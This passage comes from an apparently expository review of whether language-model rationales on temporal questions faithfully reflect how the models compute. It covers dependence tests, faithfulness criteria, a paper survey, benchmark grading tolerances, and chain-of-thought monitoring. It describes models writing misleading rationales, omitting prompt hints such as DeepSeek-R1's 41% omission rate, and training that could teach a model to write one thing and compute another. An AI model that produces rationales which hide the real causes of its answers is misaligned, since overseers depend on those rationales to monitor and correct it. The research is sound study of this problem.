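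Bhambri and colleagues used temporal questions but changed the training data rather than the finished rationales. When their small Llama model output an irrelevant fact and still gave the right answer, the answer can't have followed from that written step.

The test most similar to the reversed-question test is in *Temporal Referential Consistency*, for which Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025) rewrote TempReason questions so that each appears in two forms. One form asks which employer the historian Jaroslav Pelikan worked for right before January 1949. The other asks which he worked for right before Concordia Seminary, where he started in January 1949. The answer to both is Valparaiso University. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer to both forms for 42.2% of the pairs at best, and the same correct answer for 29.0%.

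Those figures cover only the answers, since Bajpai and Chakraborty didn't check the rationales. Agreement between two answers is also weak evidence by itself. An older model, BLOOMZ, gave matching answers to 38.8% of the pairs in one setting, but both answers were correct in only 0.2%.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tests whether an assistant notices, when a conversation resumes after a break, that a planned date has passed. The researchers score separately whether the written reasoning recognises this and whether the final advice takes it into account. If an assistant writes that the concert was yesterday and then recommends leaving early for it, it has not used its own reasoning. But when the reasoning and advice agree, the scores can't show whether the advice depended on the reasoning, because the researchers didn't change the reasoning to see if the advice would change too.

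TG-LLM would be unusually easy to test properly. A program can make consistent edits to thousands of its invented timelines. The part that reasons doesn't receive the original story, so a tester who edits the timeline, the computed facts and the rationale has changed everything that part can use except the question.

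## What may be claimed from a rationale

Without published dependence tests on temporal systems, a developer who writes that such a system explains its answers relies on weaker evidence. Usually this evidence is that the answers are right, the steps are right, or the steps read well.

### Four conditions for a faithful rationale

Barez and colleagues define a faithful rationale as a simplified account of the model's computation that gets the causes right. They divide this definition into four conditions, which the table applies to John Thompson's company (1942 to 1967) and marriage (1947 to 1953).

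| Condition | What it requires | How a rationale could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | It mentions that Thompson was born in Weston, and the answer would be the same if it denied this |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the reasoning and not from something else | The prompt contains the mistaken line "1967 − 1942 = 35", and the model copies the 35 but presents it as its own subtraction |
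| Completeness | The rationale includes every factor that mattered | The subtractions affected the answer, but so did a habit of answering that a business outlasts a marriage |
| Soundness | The steps follow correct standards of reasoning | It relies on the rule that whatever begins earlier lasts longer |

One suggested test of a step's relevance is to replace it with its opposite. The more freely a step can change without affecting the answer, the more trivial it counts as. This is only a rough guide for comparisons of durations, because many changes to a date leave the answer the same even if the model used that date.

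Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about soundness. They write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, they required a faithful rationale to be procedurally correct. Dropping that requirement makes more sense, since an unsound rationale can accurately describe a model's faulty reasoning.

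They also rank failures by how much a reader can still learn from the rationale. The worst, which they call actively misleading, is a rationale that argues for an answer produced by a hint or bias. A milder failure is a silent correction, as when a model writes "1967 − 1942 = 24" and then uses the correct value in "25 is more than 6". The answer is right, and a reader can spot the slip without access to the model.

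They are most lenient about rationales that leave out shortcuts, which they call "lossy, not false". One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59. Calling that explanation lossy seems too generous, because it describes a different method from the one researchers found inside the model.

### How many papers rely on faithful rationales

Barez and colleagues also surveyed how researchers use rationales. They took the 1,000 most recent papers in a large online repository that mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in the abstract and had at least eight pages. The papers date from April 2024 to June 2025. GPT-4o sorted them by how much they relied on rationales to explain a model:

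| Use of rationales | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| No claim that they explain the model, or only a passing one | 63.1 |
| Shown to readers as explanations, but no result depends on this | 15.2 |
| Part of the method, for example to diagnose the model's errors | 18.6 |
| Part of an argument about safety or deployment, such as human oversight | 3.1 |

The last two rows total 21.7%. According to Barez and colleagues, the central claims of these papers would fail if the rationales didn't reflect the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and in autonomous vehicles and robots (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13. The samples are small, and 14 of 35 is compatible with a true share from about 26% to 56%.

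The overall figure is probably too high. GPT-4o was given only excerpts from each paper, up to 12,000 characters, chosen partly by searching for words related to interpretability. As a check, a person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two labels were within one level of each other for 80 papers. For 10 papers, GPT-4o identified a claim that depended on faithful rationales and the person did not.

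If GPT-4o put about 22 of those 100 papers in the top two levels, as it did overall, the person disagreed with nearly half of its positive findings. The true share could then be closer to 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed. Barez and colleagues give a false positive rate of 14.3%, which is lower because it is apparently a share of the papers without such a claim, rather than of GPT-4o's positive findings.

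Most of the disagreements were about papers that use rationales inside a method, for instance as a reward signal, without claiming that the rationales explain the model. Bootstrapping uses rationales in this way. GPT-4o was instructed to count selecting training data by "reasoning quality" as relying on faithful rationales, but bootstrapping can raise accuracy whether or not the rationales are faithful. A bootstrapping paper depends on faithfulness only if it also claims that the rationales show how the model reasons.

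The results also depend heavily on the categories used. The July 2025 version counted any paper that treated rationales as a way to interpret the model, which came to 244 of 1,000. The share for autonomous systems was 63% (17 of 27) in that version and 38% in the later one. The medical share barely changed, from 38% (16 of 42) to 40% (14 of 35), so the finding that many medical papers rely on rationales looks more robust.

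### What temporal papers mean by "faithful"

Xiong and colleagues list among their contributions that TG-LLM's training teaches a model to generate "consistent and faithful" chains of thought. Their evidence is the hand check of 100 rationales, in which errors in the steps became rarer. The check supports the claim that the steps became more accurate, and one could call them faithful to the timeline, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the model's computation. The abstract's wording, "more reliable", fits the evidence better.

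Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2024) use "faithful" differently in *NARRATIVE-OF-THOUGHT*. Their task is to order events without dates. The model receives a goal, such as "business change", and a shuffled list of events. It writes a short story linking the events and then lists which event comes before which. They call the model self-faithful if the list agrees with the story, and they point out that a faithful list can still be wrong because the story may be wrong. GPT-4 compared the story with the list in 600 outputs from Llama3-8B, and people inspected some of its judgments. The alignment was 72.8%.

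Comparing the order of events in the model's story with the order in its list is more informative when the two differ. If the story puts the loan before the purchase and the list puts the purchase first, the model can't simply have copied the order from the story. If the orders match, the model may have used the story, or it may have determined the order before writing either one.

Accuracy provides some further evidence. Llama3-8B's average F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong and missing pairs of events, was 24.7 without a story and 37.8 with one. Including good stories in the worked examples raised it to 42.2. Gemma-7B, another small model, improved only when the worked examples included such stories. Writing a story can clearly help, but an average gain doesn't show that a particular list came from its story. Zhang and colleagues could test this by swapping two events in the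 story and seeing whether the list changes.

Liang and colleagues present NeSTR's reasoning as something users can inspect, which is an advantage. For a question about the historian Jaroslav Pelikan, the model writes that he worked at Valparaiso University from 1946 to 1949, and a reader can look for those dates in the source. But someone still has to check the steps, and checking shows only whether they are right.

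Liang and colleagues also write that the final output reflects only consistent and validated logic, but the same model does both the reasoning and the validating. When they removed the consistency check, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.3%. This is good evidence that asking for a check improves answers overall, but it does not guarantee that the check was right in any one response.

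### Grading steps as well as answers

Grading the steps separately can expose lucky answers, but some benchmarks combine steps and answers in a single score. LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, has a language model mark each response as correct or incorrect. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *HINDSIGHT IS 20/20*, reproduce the grading instructions for temporal questions. The grader should accept a response that either gives the right answer or "contains all the intermediate steps to get the correct answer", and should ignore errors of one in a count of days, such as 19 days when the answer is 18.

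Suppose the question is how long Thompson owned his company. A response that gives the dates 1942 and 1967 and then answers "35 years" is wrong by ten years. But it contains both dates needed to work out the answer, so a grader following these instructions could mark it correct. Longer responses may benefit most from this rule because they are more likely to include every step somewhere.

Tolerating an error of one day is sensible, because June 1 to June 19 is 18 days, or 19 if both ends count. But the instructions extend the tolerance to weeks and months, so a grader could accept "two months" when the right answer is one. Even an error of one day matters if the question is whether someone met a 30-day deadline.

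The evaluations of two newer memory systems, *TiMem* (2026) and *StateTree* (2026), still apply the same tolerance. A high temporal score on LongMemEval therefore doesn't mean that a system can count days exactly.

The choice of grader may also affect scores. Latimer and colleagues report that their memory system scored 91.0% on LongMemEval's temporal questions, compared with 82.0% for a competitor, Supermemory. Both systems used Gemini-3 to write the answers, but GPT-OSS-120B graded the first system, while Supermemory's score came from a report that used GPT-4o as the grader. Some of the nine-point gap could come from the different graders.

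It would be better to report the share of exact answers, the share within a stated tolerance, and the share of rationales in which every step is right. A program could calculate most of this if a timeline is available. A reviewer could then see whether a system finds the right dates but miscounts, or gets the right count from the wrong dates.

### The case for using rationales anyway

Faithfulness may not matter for many purposes. A reader who confirms the dates in a rationale and checks the subtractions has good grounds to accept the answer, however the model reached it, just as mathematicians accept a proof without asking how its author thought of it.

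Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of this argument. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data and then explain it with textbook knowledge. The explanation isn't faithful, but it can help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They worry that doctors will trust such explanations too much, and that systematic errors will stay hidden until someone examines the model's actual computation.

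The argument is stronger for temporal questions than for medicine, because anyone with the source can check a date in seconds. But a checked rationale justifies only one answer. To predict how a system will answer new questions, we need to know how it actually reaches its answers, and a rationale may not show this. A model that always favours businesses over marriages could still write a correct rationale about Thompson.

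The check also has to cover what the rationale leaves out. In a question about a legal time limit, a model could count the days correctly but omit an event that interrupted the period. Every date in the rationale would match the record, but the conclusion would be wrong.

Another argument is that when a model can't solve a problem without writing, the text holds intermediate results that the model needs later, so the writing is part of the computation. This probably applies to some harder temporal questions, such as those about legal time limits, where reasoning improved GPT-5.4's scores. Barez and colleagues accept that written steps can cause an answer in such cases, and recommend assessing faithfulness task by task. They add that the benefit may partly come from the extra computation that writing allows, whatever the words mean.

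Rationales can also be useful for monitoring, which requires much less than a full explanation. If a model writes, "The story gives no end date, so I will assume 2013," a reviewer can reject the answer for that assumption alone, even if the rationale leaves out most of what the model did. Barez and colleagues agree that rationales have proved useful as a monitoring signal, citing *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues (December 2025) among other studies.

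The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues also cite tests by Chua and Evans in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints in the prompt 59% of the time. That is far more often than DeepSeek-V3, which mentioned them 7% of the time, but R1 still left out the hint in 41% of cases.

Finally, some people think faithfulness is too strict a standard because humans also give false accounts of their own reasoning. Barez and colleagues reply that, in critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and direct evidence. For temporal questions, this reply supports the objection, since a timeline is such a document. They argue more convincingly that training can teach a model to write one thing and compute another, a risk that Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning illustrates. They also note that researchers may inspect a model's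 activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's brain.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

It is much easier to show that the steps in a rationale affected an answer than to show that nothing else did. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues estimate how much each part of a rationale changes the probability of the text that follows, without examining the model's activations. For Thompson's story, such a method might show that writing "25 years" made the answer "true" more likely, but it would not rule out a habit that also pushed the model towards that answer.

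A tester probably can't rule out every other influence on a large model's answer, because they can only look for influences they have thought of or can find in the activations. A developer should therefore almost never claim that a rationale gives the full cause of an answer. They can realistically make the weaker claim that the answer depended on the steps, and for many uses, showing that the steps are right is enough.

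| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | It matches a known answer, exactly or within a stated tolerance | A convincing rationale |
| The steps are right | A person or program has checked every date, calculation and connection against the source, and looked for relevant facts left out | A right answer, or the model's own review of its steps |
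| The answer depended on the steps | Changing the steps changes the answer as it should, over many questions of the same kind | Agreement between the steps and the answer, or higher average accuracy with written steps |
| The steps are the full cause | Evidence of dependence, plus tests that vary other possible influences while keeping the steps fixed, and a study of the activations that finds no other route | A test for one suspected influence, such as a planted hint |
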